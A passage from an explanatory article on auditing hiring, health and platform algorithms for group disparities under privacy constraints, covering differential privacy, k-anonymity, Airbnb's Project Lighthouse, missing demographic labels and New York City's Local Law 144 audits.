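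They object to improvised measures like these because nobody knows how much privacy such measures provide, and they can distort an auditor's statistical tests. They recommend that platforms use methods whose effects on privacy and accuracy can be calculated, such as differential privacy.

### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them also contains the records of one more person. Let M be a procedure that produces published figures from a dataset and involves some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results:

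Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Either dataset can be D, so including one person can raise or lower the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1 and 20 when it is 3. A common variant adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side, which roughly means that the guarantee may be weaker with probability δ.

*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020), which Facebook funded, explains what ε means for someone testing whether a particular person is in the data. If the test has a 5% chance of a false positive, its chance of detecting someone who is in the data is at most e^ε × 5%, which is about 8% at ε = 0.5 and 14% at ε = 1. At ε = 3 the limit is 100%, so this form of the guarantee no longer restricts detection.

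Differential privacy limits only what readers can learn from the inclusion of one person's records. Even a small ε does not stop them from drawing conclusions about that person from results for a group. If an audit shows that an employer rejects nearly everyone over 60, readers can guess that a 62-year-old applicant was rejected, even if the employer left that applicant out of the data.

The usual way to publish a count with this guarantee is the Laplace mechanism. The data holder draws a random number r from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, adds it to the true count and publishes the sum. The density of the distribution is:

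f(r) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|r|)

The noise's probability density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε for every step of 1 in either direction. Suppose the true count is 152 without a certain person and 153 with them. Any published value x is |x − 152| away from the first count and |x − 153| away from the second, and these distances differ by at most 1. The density at x therefore differs by a factor of at most e^ε between the two cases, as differential privacy requires.

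The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, which is about 14 people at ε = 0.1. It is the same for every count, large or small, so its effect on a rate depends on the size of the group:

| Group size | Noise in a rate at ε = 0.1 (standard deviation) | Sampling error for a rate of 50% (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 20,000 | 0.07 points | 0.35 points |

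When a group is 100 times as large, the added noise in its rate falls to a hundredth, but the sampling error falls only to a tenth. For rates near 50%, the noise and the sampling error are equal in a group of 8/ε² people, which is 800 at ε = 0.1 and 32 at ε = 0.5. In much larger groups, an auditor will barely notice the noise.

Confusion matrices suit this mechanism well. Each person appears in only one cell of one group's table, so the data holder can add separate noise to every cell and the full set of tables still satisfies the definition with a single ε. If the groups overlap, this no longer holds. A person who appears in one table by race and another by sex affects two counts, so publishing both tables with the same noise doubles ε.

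### Why the auditor has to know ε

An auditor can allow for noise only if the data holder reveals how much it added. Suppose the employer in the first hiring example has already made its group sizes public and adds noise with ε = 0.1 to the two counts of people invited. The sampling variance of the gap stays the same, but the auditor has to add the variance of the noise in each group's rate:

gap ± 1.96 × √( sampling variance + 2/(ε²n_A²) + 2/(ε²n_B²) )

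With 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, the noise raises the margin of error from 6.2 points to about 10.4. An auditor who doesn't know about the noise will still use 6.2. The supposed 95% interval will contain the true gap only about 76% of the time, and if there is no gap, the auditor will report one about 24% of the time instead of 5%. The formula uses the group sizes as well as ε, so a table that gives only percentages isn't enough.

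Publishing ε and the method does not harm privacy, because the guarantee does not depend on keeping them secret. Kifer and colleagues recommend publishing the code too, so that users know exactly what happened to the data and others can look for mistakes.

The data holder should also explain what ε protects. When Facebook released counts of how users had viewed and shared web links, its guarantee covered single actions, such as one click, rather than all of a person's actions. An ε of 0.001 per action gives someone with 1,000 actions roughly the protection of ε = 1, and someone with 3,000 actions the weaker protection of ε = 3. Facebook added enough noise to give 99% of users protection close to a guarantee for the whole person, but the most active users had less. An auditor who compares two releases by their ε values could easily miss a difference in what those values protect.

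### How repeated questions use up the budget

Each new release about the same people weakens their protection, because fresh noise averages out. Someone who could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers would reduce the standard deviation from 14 people to 1.4. If a data holder publishes two tables with ε = 0.1 each, together they guarantee only ε = 0.2, and ten such tables guarantee only ε = 1. These sums are upper limits, and more careful accounting can often show that the true figure is lower.

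The noise also stops the subtraction attack. If the employer had added it to both versions of group B's table, the difference between the two noisy counts would have had a standard deviation of 20, too large for anyone to detect a single person's data.

A data holder who splits a total privacy budget of 0.1 evenly across ten questions has 0.01 for each, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of 141 people. Calculations on figures that are already public use none of the budget, so an auditor can derive every metric from the same noisy confusion matrix. It therefore helps to decide which groups to compare before requesting the first table.

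Adding table cells together also adds their noise. An auditor who tries to save privacy budget by requesting a single table that divides people by every characteristic at once, then adding up its cells as needed, will therefore get noisier totals. At ε = 0.1, a total made from 30 cells has noise with a standard deviation of 77 people, compared with 14 if the holder publishes the total directly.

If several auditors want to use the same data, the holder has to decide whether they share a privacy budget. According to Kifer and colleagues, a shared budget preserves the privacy guarantee even if the auditors combine all their results, but it may run out quickly. Separate budgets last longer, but the guarantee then depends on contracts that forbid the auditors from sharing their results. Separate budgets therefore seem poorly suited to audits, since comparing results is one of the main ways auditors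 catch each other's mistakes.

### Small groups, ratios and negative counts

Because the noise is the same for every count, it distorts results for the smallest groups most. Suppose an employer invited ten of 30 applicants from a small group, such as older women from one ethnic minority. At ε = 0.1, the noise in the invitation rate has a standard deviation of 47 points, which makes the figure useless. At ε = 1, it is 4.7 points, less than the sampling error of about 9 points. The choice between these two settings hardly matters when comparing large groups, but it determines whether a group this small can be audited at all. A larger ε also weakens protection for people who are easy to recognise because there are so few of them.

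Ratios need particular care because noise can change which group appears to have the highest selection rate, the standard used in the impact ratio. Suppose the employer also invited 20 of 40 applicants from a third group. This 50% rate equals group A's, so group A's impact ratio should be 1. At ε = 0.1, the noise has an 18% chance of adding ten or more people to the small group's count. That group's apparent rate is then at least 75%, and if group A's own count is about right, A's impact ratio falls to 0.67 or less, below the warning level of 0.8. The more small groups there are, the more likely it is that noise will inflate one group's rate and distort the ratios for the rest. An auditor can avoid this by choosing a large reference group in advance or by using differences instead of ratios.

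Noise can also produce impossible results, such as −6 people in a cell. It is tempting to replace negative counts with zero, but this biases the data, as Kifer and colleagues warn. If the true count is c, clipping raises the average published value by:

(1/(2ε)) × e^(−εc)

When negative counts are clipped to zero at ε = 0.1, an empty cell will show 5 people on average, while a cell of 50 is almost unaffected. If the employer invited none of the 30 people in a small group, the clipped table would show an average invitation rate of 17%, hiding much of the disparity. Facebook left the negative numbers in its release of link data for this reason. Auditors can clip the counts themselves but cannot recover the noisy values from a clipped table, so data holders should publish the noisy values and can add a tidied version if they wish.

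### Letting the platform run the test

In the cases so far, the data holder supplies both the people and the results. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose a division of labour for social media platforms in which the auditor supplies the people. They focus on relevance scores, the platform's predictions of how likely each user is to engage with a post or an advert, because these scores largely determine who sees what. The test has four steps:

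1. The auditor chooses something to test, such as an advert for an engineering job, and uploads it with lists of users. Each demographic group has its own list. The auditor knows the users' group labels because they are volunteers who supplied them, or because the platform provided a random sample of users who had disclosed them.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each user, as it would for a real advert, but keeps passing factors such as the time of day the same for everyone.
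3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to every count and returns the noisy counts.
4. The auditor compares the groups with whatever metric suits the question.

The auditor never sees individual scores, which could reveal private information. For example, a high score for an advert about disability insurance suggests that the user is disabled or cares for someone who is. The platform keeps its code and model secret and doesn't have to collect anyone's race or sex, although it might be able to guess what the people on each list have in common.

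Imana and colleagues work out how many people an auditor would need for a job advert. The auditor looks only at qualified users and asks whether the share of people who receive any given score differs between two groups by more than α. With g groups, k possible scores and a chance δ of error, the number of qualified people needed in each group is:

- without noise: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2gk/δ)
- with noise: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3gk/δ), as long as ε is greater than α/2

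For two groups, 100 possible scores, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it, or 4.17 times as many. The researchers prove that the factor cannot exceed 6.34 and argue that it will usually be about 4. They consider samples of this size realistic, since earlier outside audits of social media used several thousand people.

The noise probably increases the required sample size by less than a factor of 4. The proof gives a factor of 4 because it divides the permitted error equally between sampling and noise, and halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the sample. In this example, the result has to hold for any ε above 0.1. At ε = 1, the noise takes up much less of the permitted error, and about 660 people per group are enough to satisfy the same inequalities.

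The choice of α is a bigger problem. The researchers describe 0.2 as comparable to the four-fifths rule, but that rule concerns a ratio and α is a difference. If the platform gave a certain score to 10% of one group and 5% of the other, the ratio would be 0.5, but the difference would be 0.05, well within the limit. To test for a gap of 5 points, the auditor would need about 7,200 people per group without noise and 30,000 with it.

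Comparing the groups one score at a time can also miss an extreme disparity. Suppose the members of one group are spread evenly over scores 1 to 50 and those of the other over scores 51 to 100. Everyone in the second group outranks everyone in the first, but the algorithm passes the test because the groups' shares at any single score differ by only 2 percentage points. The paper's method for continuous scores is better because it compares the share of each group above every cut-off. Auditors should use it for whole-number scores too. It requires adding up many noisy counts, but with 1,879 people per group and ε = 1, the noise would shift the shares by only about half a percentage point.

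The scheme relies on the platform's honesty. The platform knows it is being audited, and has to use the same algorithm as for ordinary users and report the scores truthfully apart from the noise. Imana and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, but argue that legal penalties and the fear of bad publicity would discourage cheating, and point to the consequences Volkswagen faced for breaking emissions rules. Platforms can also make honest mistakes, as Facebook did when it accidentally gave researchers faulty data in an earlier sharing programme and undermined the studies that relied on it. Added noise makes both cheating and mistakes harder to detect, because an auditor can't tell whether a slightly odd count is due to the noise or to one of these problems.

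Imana and colleagues had not yet tried their proposal with a platform when they published it. Access to platform data was meanwhile becoming more restricted. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) followed four large platforms up to the end of 2024 and found that they had reduced researchers' access while keeping or expanding data deals with commercial partners. X ended free access in 2023 and introduced prices of up to $5,000 a month. Burnat and Davidson also recommend differentially private query systems, and they argue that the remaining barriers are institutional rather than technical. The calculations above support that argument for comparisons between groups of several thousand people. A technical barrier remains for groups of a few dozen, because noise strong enough to protect the members well also hides how the algorithm treats them.

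## Records with details removed or blurred

Auditors who want to regroup people, or find out why a gap exists, need records with one row per person. A data holder can make such a file less revealing in five common ways before sharing it. The right-hand column of this table applies to files where each record still contains the algorithm's decision and the person's group label.

| Practice | What the data holder does | Effect on the rates for each group |
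|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes | None |
| Removing columns | Leaves out a type of information, such as occupation, for everyone | None |
| Coarsening | Replaces exact values with ranges, such as ages 30 to 39 | None, unless it merges groups that the auditor wants to compare |
| Suppressing rare records | Deletes the rows of people with unusual details | Can move the rates up or down |
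| Subsampling | Shares a random selection of rows | Right on average, but less precise |

Coarsening does the most harm when the data holder applies it to the characteristic being tested. If ages are grouped into bands of 35 to 44 and 45 to 54, an auditor can't check how an employer treats people over 40. Auditors can easily account for a random subsample, because they can calculate the loss of precision with a standard formula. With 30% of the rows, the margin of error is about 1.8 times as wide. There is no such formula for suppression, because the deleted rows aren't a random selection.

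### How k-anonymity decides which rows to delete

Data holders often suppress records to make a table k-anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, who found Governor Weld's medical record, helped develop this standard. It concerns quasi-identifiers, details such as age, sex and district that don't name anyone but could single a person out in combination. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers appears in at least k rows or in none. Someone who knows all of a person's quasi-identifiers then can't narrow the search to fewer than k rows.

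Here are ten job applicants whose employer wants to share their records with k = 2. The quasi-identifiers are group, age and district.

| Row | Group | Age | District | Invited | Rows with the same details once ages are in ten-year bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 31 | North | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | A | 34 | North | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | A | 38 | North | No | 3 |
| 4 | A | 42 | South | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | A | 45 | South | No | 3 |
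| 6 | A | 47 | South | No | 3 |
| 7 | B | 33 | North | Yes | 2 |
| 8 | B | 36 | North | No | 2 |
| 9 | B | 44 | South | No | 1 |
| 10 | B | 52 | North | No | 1 |

No two applicants are the same age, so every row is unique at first. Grouping ages into ten-year bands gives eight of the rows at least one match. Rows 9 and 10, both from group B, still have no match, so the employer deletes them.

In the full table, the employer invited three of six people in group A (50%) and one of four in group B (25%), a gap of −25 points and an impact ratio of 0.5. In the shared table, only two people from group B remain and one of them was invited, so the gap is zero and the ratio is 1. At k = 3, the employer would also have to delete rows 7 and 8, which would leave no one from group B in the file.

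Small groups lose a larger share of their rows because their members have fewer people to match. Suppose an employer's applicants are spread evenly over 50 combinations of age band and district. To reach k = 5, the employer would have to delete about 0.2% of the rows in a group of 600, 4% in a group of 400 and over 99% in a group of 30.

The deletions can also push the gap in either direction. Removing a rejected member of the disadvantaged group, or an invited member of the other group, makes the gap look smaller, and removing the opposite cases makes it look larger. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for measures of discrimination used in data mining. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) tests how anonymisation affects fairness in machine learning. In its tests, moderate suppression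 sometimes improved the parity metrics slightly by removing outliers, and sometimes left them stable or made them worse. An auditor who knows only that the holder deleted rare records can't correct for this. With a count of deleted rows by group and decision, the auditor could restore the true rates, but in a table this small the count would also reveal what the deletions were meant to hide.

Instead of deleting anyone, the employer could have dropped the district column and put everybody in a single age band, 30 to 59. The six people in group A would then match one another, and so would the four in group B. That table is 4-anonymous, which is stronger protection, and it keeps the 25-point gap. The auditor could no longer compare ages or districts, but this is the better choice for comparing the two groups.

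Like a table of counts, a k-anonymous table can still reveal a person's result when everyone in a matching set has the same result. That would happen here if the employer had rejected both people in rows 7 and 8.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb built a large measurement system around k-anonymity after outsiders found discrimination on its site. In *Discrimination Against Airbnb Guests with Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky*, Edelman describes how the three researchers sent booking requests to more than 6,000 hosts from guest accounts that differed only in name. Hosts were roughly 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names. The experiment needed no company data, but it could only test invented guests.

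For real guests, Airbnb had no record of race, and hosts react to the race they perceive anyway. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, set out the company's method, known as Project Lighthouse:

1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software makes the counts k-anonymous, gives each row a random code and discards the link between the codes and the user accounts.
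3. An outside research partner receives the codes with each guest's first name and profile photo, in a file that only the partner can decrypt. People there record which race they perceive.
4. The partner returns only the codes and the perceived races, and Airbnb joins them to the counts. If everyone in a set of matching rows has the same perceived race, the software changes one label at random, so that nobody can be certain of any guest's label.
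5. Airbnb strips out the codes, measures the gap in acceptance rates and deletes the data after 30 days.

The paper's five-guest example shows how the second step can change a rate. Four of the guests each have one or two acceptances and one or two rejections, and the fifth has 11 acceptances and one rejection. To reach k = 2, the software averages the counts of two similar guests, which doesn't change the totals, and deletes the fifth guest. The deletion lowers the hosts' acceptance rate from 74% (17 of 23 requests) to 55% (6 of 11).

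To see what happens at full scale, Basu and colleagues simulated between 150,000 and 600,000 requests. Half of the simulated hosts used a changed version of the site that narrowed the gap between two groups of guests by a known amount, from 1 to 2.25 percentage points. The team ran each setup about 1,000 times and checked how well the anonymised data recovered the change. These are the results for 400,000 requests and a true narrowing of 1 point:

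| k | Average narrowing measured | Understated by | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not anonymised) | 0.99 points | 0.9% | 0.49 points |
| 5 | 0.97 points | 3.4% | 0.50 points |
| 10 | 0.95 points | 5.5% | 0.52 points |
| 50 | 0.93 points | 6.6% | 0.58 points |
| 100 | 0.89 points | 11.3% | 0.64 points |

The averages have standard errors of 1.5 to 2% of the true change, so chance could account for much of the understatement at k = 5, but not at k = 100. The smallest change that the team could detect four times out of five grew by up to a quarter of a point (0 to 20%) at k = 5 or 10, and by a quarter to half a point at k = 100. Judging by the standard deviations, Airbnb would need about 6% more requests at k = 5 and 67% more at k = 100 to make up for the extra variation, but larger samples did not reduce the understatement. The team chose k = 5.

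Basu and colleagues are not sure what causes the understatement, but they point out that the software is more likely to alter the records of very active guests, whose counts are more often unique. The random relabelling probably contributes little, because it altered at most 0.2% of labels in most simulations with k of 5 or more. In those simulations, fewer than 1% of rows were in sets with a single label, and the software changes only one row in each such set.

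These numbers are encouraging for comparing two large groups, but the simulation leaves out the problem in the ten-row table. It assigned guests to groups at random, so guests with unusual booking histories were about equally common in each. If frequent travellers are more common in one real group, anonymisation will distort that group's figures more. Basu and colleagues also warn that the loss would be greater in a breakdown by region, where fewer guests have matching records.

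The scheme's privacy depends on confidentiality agreements and security reviews as well as k-anonymity. The agreements and reviews have to address the risk that someone at the research partner matches profile photos with public ones and so links names to perceived races. Basu and colleagues rate the likelihood of this as high.

According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update*, more than 90% of booking attempts in 2021 succeeded for every perceived racial group in the US, and the widest gap was between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as white. Skift's *Airbnb Says It's Narrowed the Racial Gap in Booking Success Rates* reports the company's announcement that the gap with white guests had shrunk by 2023. At k = 5, the anonymisation is unlikely to have produced or hidden a meaningful change. But Airbnb measured its own performance and deletes the data after 30 days, so an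 outside auditor can't check the results later.

### When a missing column changes the answer

Zaccour and colleagues point out that a missing column affects the parity metrics only if the auditor has to get the algorithm's decisions from the incomplete rows.

Suppose an employer's algorithm invites only applicants who have a degree and have never taken a career break. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, including 60 with degrees. Among those with degrees, 6 in group A and 24 in group B have taken a break, so the algorithm invites 54 people from A and 36 from B. The employer removes the career-break column before sharing the file.

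If the file includes the decisions, the auditor counts 54 and 36 and finds the full 18-point gap. If the auditor has to submit the rows to the algorithm, the result depends on how the algorithm handles blanks. If it treats a blank as "no break", it invites 60 people from each group and the gap disappears. A replica that the auditor trains on the incomplete file would also miss the gap, unless another column, such as years in work, gives the same information.

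A missing column can also create a gap between groups. For example, an algorithm might accept either a degree or equivalent work experience. In group A, 60 people qualify through a degree, while in group B, 30 qualify through a degree and 30 through experience. The real algorithm invites 60 people from each group. Without the experience column, it invites 60 from group A and 30 from group B, and the auditor wrongly reports a gap.

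The same distinction applies to an old argument about COMPAS. Zaccour and colleagues mention a suggestion that ProPublica's file lacked some of the tool's inputs, which may have altered its parity metrics. The missing inputs seem unlikely to have affected the published error rates, because the reporters had the actual scores. They would be a much bigger problem for anyone using the file to work out how COMPAS calculates its scores. Zaccour and colleagues similarly say of audits in general that removing a column can mislead an auditor who needs to know all of the model's inputs, even when the parity metrics don't change.

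### What full records revealed about a health algorithm

The best example of how useful extra columns are comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the most widely used products with the help of a large academic hospital. They had records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including the algorithm's inputs and scores, later medical costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew what the algorithm was designed to predict.

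An auditor who saw only scores and selections by race would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average white patient at the 50th. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile, and 17.7% of those patients were Black, compared with 11.9% of the whole sample. The algorithm therefore selected Black patients about 1.6 times as often as white patients.

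Adding the outcome that the algorithm predicts, the cost of a patient's care in the following year, would not have changed this impression. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with illness. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. This happened because less money is spent on Black patients' care, $1,801 less per year than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill they are. When the researchers simulated replacing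 healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill, the Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Because Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, they could also test a remedy. They trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions.

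A summary table of the average number of conditions by race and score is enough to show this bias to someone who knows what to look for, but the hospital would have had no obvious reason to produce one. A data holder who shared only what a standard parity check requires would also have left out laboratory results, because the algorithm doesn't use them to calculate its scores.

### The dispute over minimisation

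A privacy officer could reasonably object to handing over a file like that one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation says personal data must be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) consider this wording largely unclear in computational terms. An auditor's purpose is especially hard to specify in advance, because part of the job is to find problems that nobody has thought of.

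*Auditing Algorithms* (Galdon Clavell, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020), which has "the risks of data minimization" in its subtitle, is based on an audit of REM!X, a prototype app from the Spanish company Alpha Health that suggested activities to reduce anxiety and stress. According to the full report, *Ethics Audit* (Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues, 2020), the auditors recommended early on that the company collect less personal data, particularly on gender and location. Alpha Health agreed, and this advice was part of the reason that the training data contained no protected characteristics when the auditors came to test for bias.

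As a result, the auditors couldn't tell whether the app suggested painting one's nails more often to women than to men. They read the recommendations, interviewed staff and sorted 206 app store comments by the apparent sex of the writer, finding 61 by women and 23 by men. They reported no direct evidence of discrimination, but this means little because the audit had no way of measuring it. They also decided against collecting sensitive data from a new sample of users, because the app posed little risk and the collection would have created risks of its own. That seems a fair judgement for a wellness app, but it would be much harder to defend for software that decides who gets a job or a benefit.

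Good evidence also supports the privacy argument. Martín Zamorano and colleagues cite research showing that four location points can identify a person. They told Alpha Health that its data were only pseudonymised even after it removed location, because the remaining details could still identify someone in combination. Zaccour and colleagues also consider pseudonymisation insufficient protection for data that an organisation publishes. A company can't leak data it never collected, or use them to discriminate on purpose.

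The two sides are closer than this suggests. The digital rights group Access Now campaigns for strict minimisation, yet its *Why we need data minimization safeguards now (and how to do it)* recommends letting organisations collect data on protected groups for civil rights audits, provided that a strong data protection framework is in place. Zaccour and colleagues think that minimised records can be sufficient for auditors with privileged access, once there are formal standards for what an audit requires. The remaining dispute is mostly over who decides what data is necessary, and when. An organisation that holds full records can give an auditor more if the first file proves inadequate, but one that decided not to collect some data, as with REM!X, cannot supply it later.

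Martín Zamorano and colleagues suggest collecting protected characteristics for a limited group of users before launch, and running trials with more than 200 people. Only those who take part face the privacy risk, but 200 people is too few for most purposes. Even an audit of 250 records would miss the gap in the first hiring example about half the time.

Zaccour and colleagues propose minimising data earlier, when an organisation builds its model. Many models would predict about as well from a few strong inputs. An organisation that uses only those has less data to leak and fewer columns to remove before an audit. It would still have to keep group labels for the auditor, even if the model doesn't use them.

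## When group labels are missing

Many organisations have group labels for only some of the people their algorithm judged, or for none of them.

### Why nobody recorded them

Some people have good reasons not to state their race or sex. A job applicant can't be sure that the person making the decision won't see the answer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring audits, cites research finding that employers' published diversity statements can increase discrimination by persuading minority applicants to disclose information that then triggers biased decisions. The options on the form also may not suit everyone. New York's audits use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories.

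Organisations may not have the group labels an audit needs. Airbnb had no record of its guests' race, and the company behind REM!X collected less personal data on its auditors' advice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) adds that some institutions collect labels but record them inconsistently. Legal risk also discourages collection. Wright and colleagues describe "deliberate ignorance", in which a company avoids measuring a disparity because the result could become evidence against it. They are discussing whether employers commission audits, but the same incentive applies to collecting labels.

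### Random gaps and gaps with a pattern

In the first hiring example, the employer invited 300 of 600 people in group A and 152 of 400 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.76. Suppose some of the labels are missing and the auditor leaves those people out:

| Who has no label | Group A's apparent rate | Group B's apparent rate | Apparent ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| A random half of all applicants | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
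| A random half of group B | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Half of the rejected applicants in both groups | 67% | 55% | 0.83 |
| Half of the rejected applicants in group B only | 50% | 55% | 1.10 |

Statisticians call labels "missing completely at random" when everyone is equally likely to lack one, as in the second row. The audit's estimates are then less precise but still right on average. Labels are "missing not at random" when the chance of lacking one depends on the missing label itself, as in the third row, where only members of group B lack them. This doesn't bias the selection rates here, because invited and rejected members of group B are equally likely to lack a label.

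Missing labels can mislead the auditor when they are related to the decision. For example, an employer might ask applicants for their race in a survey after telling them the result, and rejected applicants might be less willing to reply. The ratio then rises above the 0.8 warning level even though both groups respond in the same way. If only the rejected members of group B don't reply, perhaps because they suspect discrimination, the finding reverses. The auditor can't tell from the labelled records alone which of these situations applies.

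### The worst case

An auditor who doesn't want to guess can calculate how far the missing labels could move the result. Suppose another employer selected 200 of 400 people in group A (50%) and 129 of 300 in group B (43%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.86. It also selected 120 of another 300 people who have no label.

The ratio is lowest if all 120 selected people without labels belong to group A and all 180 rejected ones belong to group B:

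- Group A: (200 + 120) / (400 + 120) = 61.5%
- Group B: 129 / (300 + 180) = 26.9%
- Ratio: 0.44

It is highest if they are the other way round:

- Group A: 200 / (400 + 180) = 34.5%
- Group B: (129 + 120) / (300 + 120) = 59.3%
- Ratio: 1.72

At the upper end, group A is the disadvantaged group, and its own impact ratio is 0.58. So an audit could report 0.86 despite severe discrimination against either group.

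A file ten times as large with the same proportions would give the same range, whereas a confidence interval would narrow. The range narrows only when fewer labels are missing. If 30 people were unlabelled instead of 300, and the employer had selected 12 of those 30, the range would run from 0.79 to 0.94.

The extreme cases are very unlikely, and an auditor can narrow the range by assuming something about the 300 people:

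| Assumption about the people without labels | Possible ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 to 1.72 |
| They divide between groups A and B in the same 4:3 proportion as the labelled people | 0.54 to 1.66 |
| In each group, the employer selected them at a rate within 10 points of the rate for labelled people | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| In each group, the employer selected them at the same rate as labelled people | 0.86 |

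Knowing how many of the unlabelled people belong to each group barely narrows the range unless the auditor also knows something about which of them the employer selected. The third assumption rules out a reversal, but the ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

Most audits rely on the last assumption without stating it, because they drop the people without labels. The auditor can partly check it. If it were true, the employer should have selected between 43% and 50% of the unlabelled people, depending on their mix of groups, but it selected 40%. If the unlabelled people split 4:3, the expected rate is 47%, and a difference of 7 points or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Either most of these people belong to group B, or the assumption is probably wrong.

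The most reliable way to narrow the range is to recover some of the labels, for instance by recontacting a random sample of the unlabelled people. Guessing labels from names and addresses is cheaper but introduces new errors.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates how missing labels affect real audits. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to assess candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers and agencies must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Wright and colleagues put the penalties at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

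The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to hiring software whose output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can therefore have different duties if they use the same product differently.

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, a "scoring rate" takes the place of the selection rate. This is the share of a category that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor does the calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. On its website, the employer has to publish:

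- the rates and impact ratios, with the number of applicants in each category
- the number of people the tool assessed whose category is unknown
- the source of the data and an explanation of them
- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool

The summary has to stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and it requires no particular action after a bad result, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

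The rates and ratios leave out people whose category is unknown. The employer has to publish how many of these people there are, but not how many of them the tool selected. The department also prohibits auditors from imputing or inferring the missing labels.

In the rule's example, the tool assessed 1,390 men, 1,181 women and 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The impact ratio for women is 0.98, and it stays at or above 0.8 however the 250 are divided between the sexes. The example is much less informative about the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the employer selected seven. If all 250 unlabelled people belonged to this group, the group's selection rate could be anything from 3% to 96%.

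Another provision lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary includes a justification and the category's size and selection rate. The auditor could therefore omit the ratio for these 17 women, which is the only one below 0.8 in the example (0.789). Omitting it is statistically defensible, since selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But it also means that the smallest groups may never get a usable result.

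### Pooled and invented data

An audit under Local Law 144 normally has to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and these may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The employers don't need to have been hiring for the same kind of job, so the pooled rates can hide or even reverse a gap that exists at each employer.

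If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, which the rule defines as anything other than historical data. An employer with three years of sufficient records can't do this, but the department hasn't said how many records are enough or set any standard for test data. The summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. In its guidance, the department also points employers who collect no demographic data to this option. An employer that never asks applicants for their race or sex may therefore be able to publish an audit that doesn't measure its own decisions.

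### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the results.

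Labels were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. One auditor used a pass mark and reported that tools had passed even when most applicants' labels were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

As published, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone. To see how much the missing labels could matter, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios. Suppose that a of the n labelled members of a group were selected, and that x people have no label. If all x belonged to that group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

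a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x)

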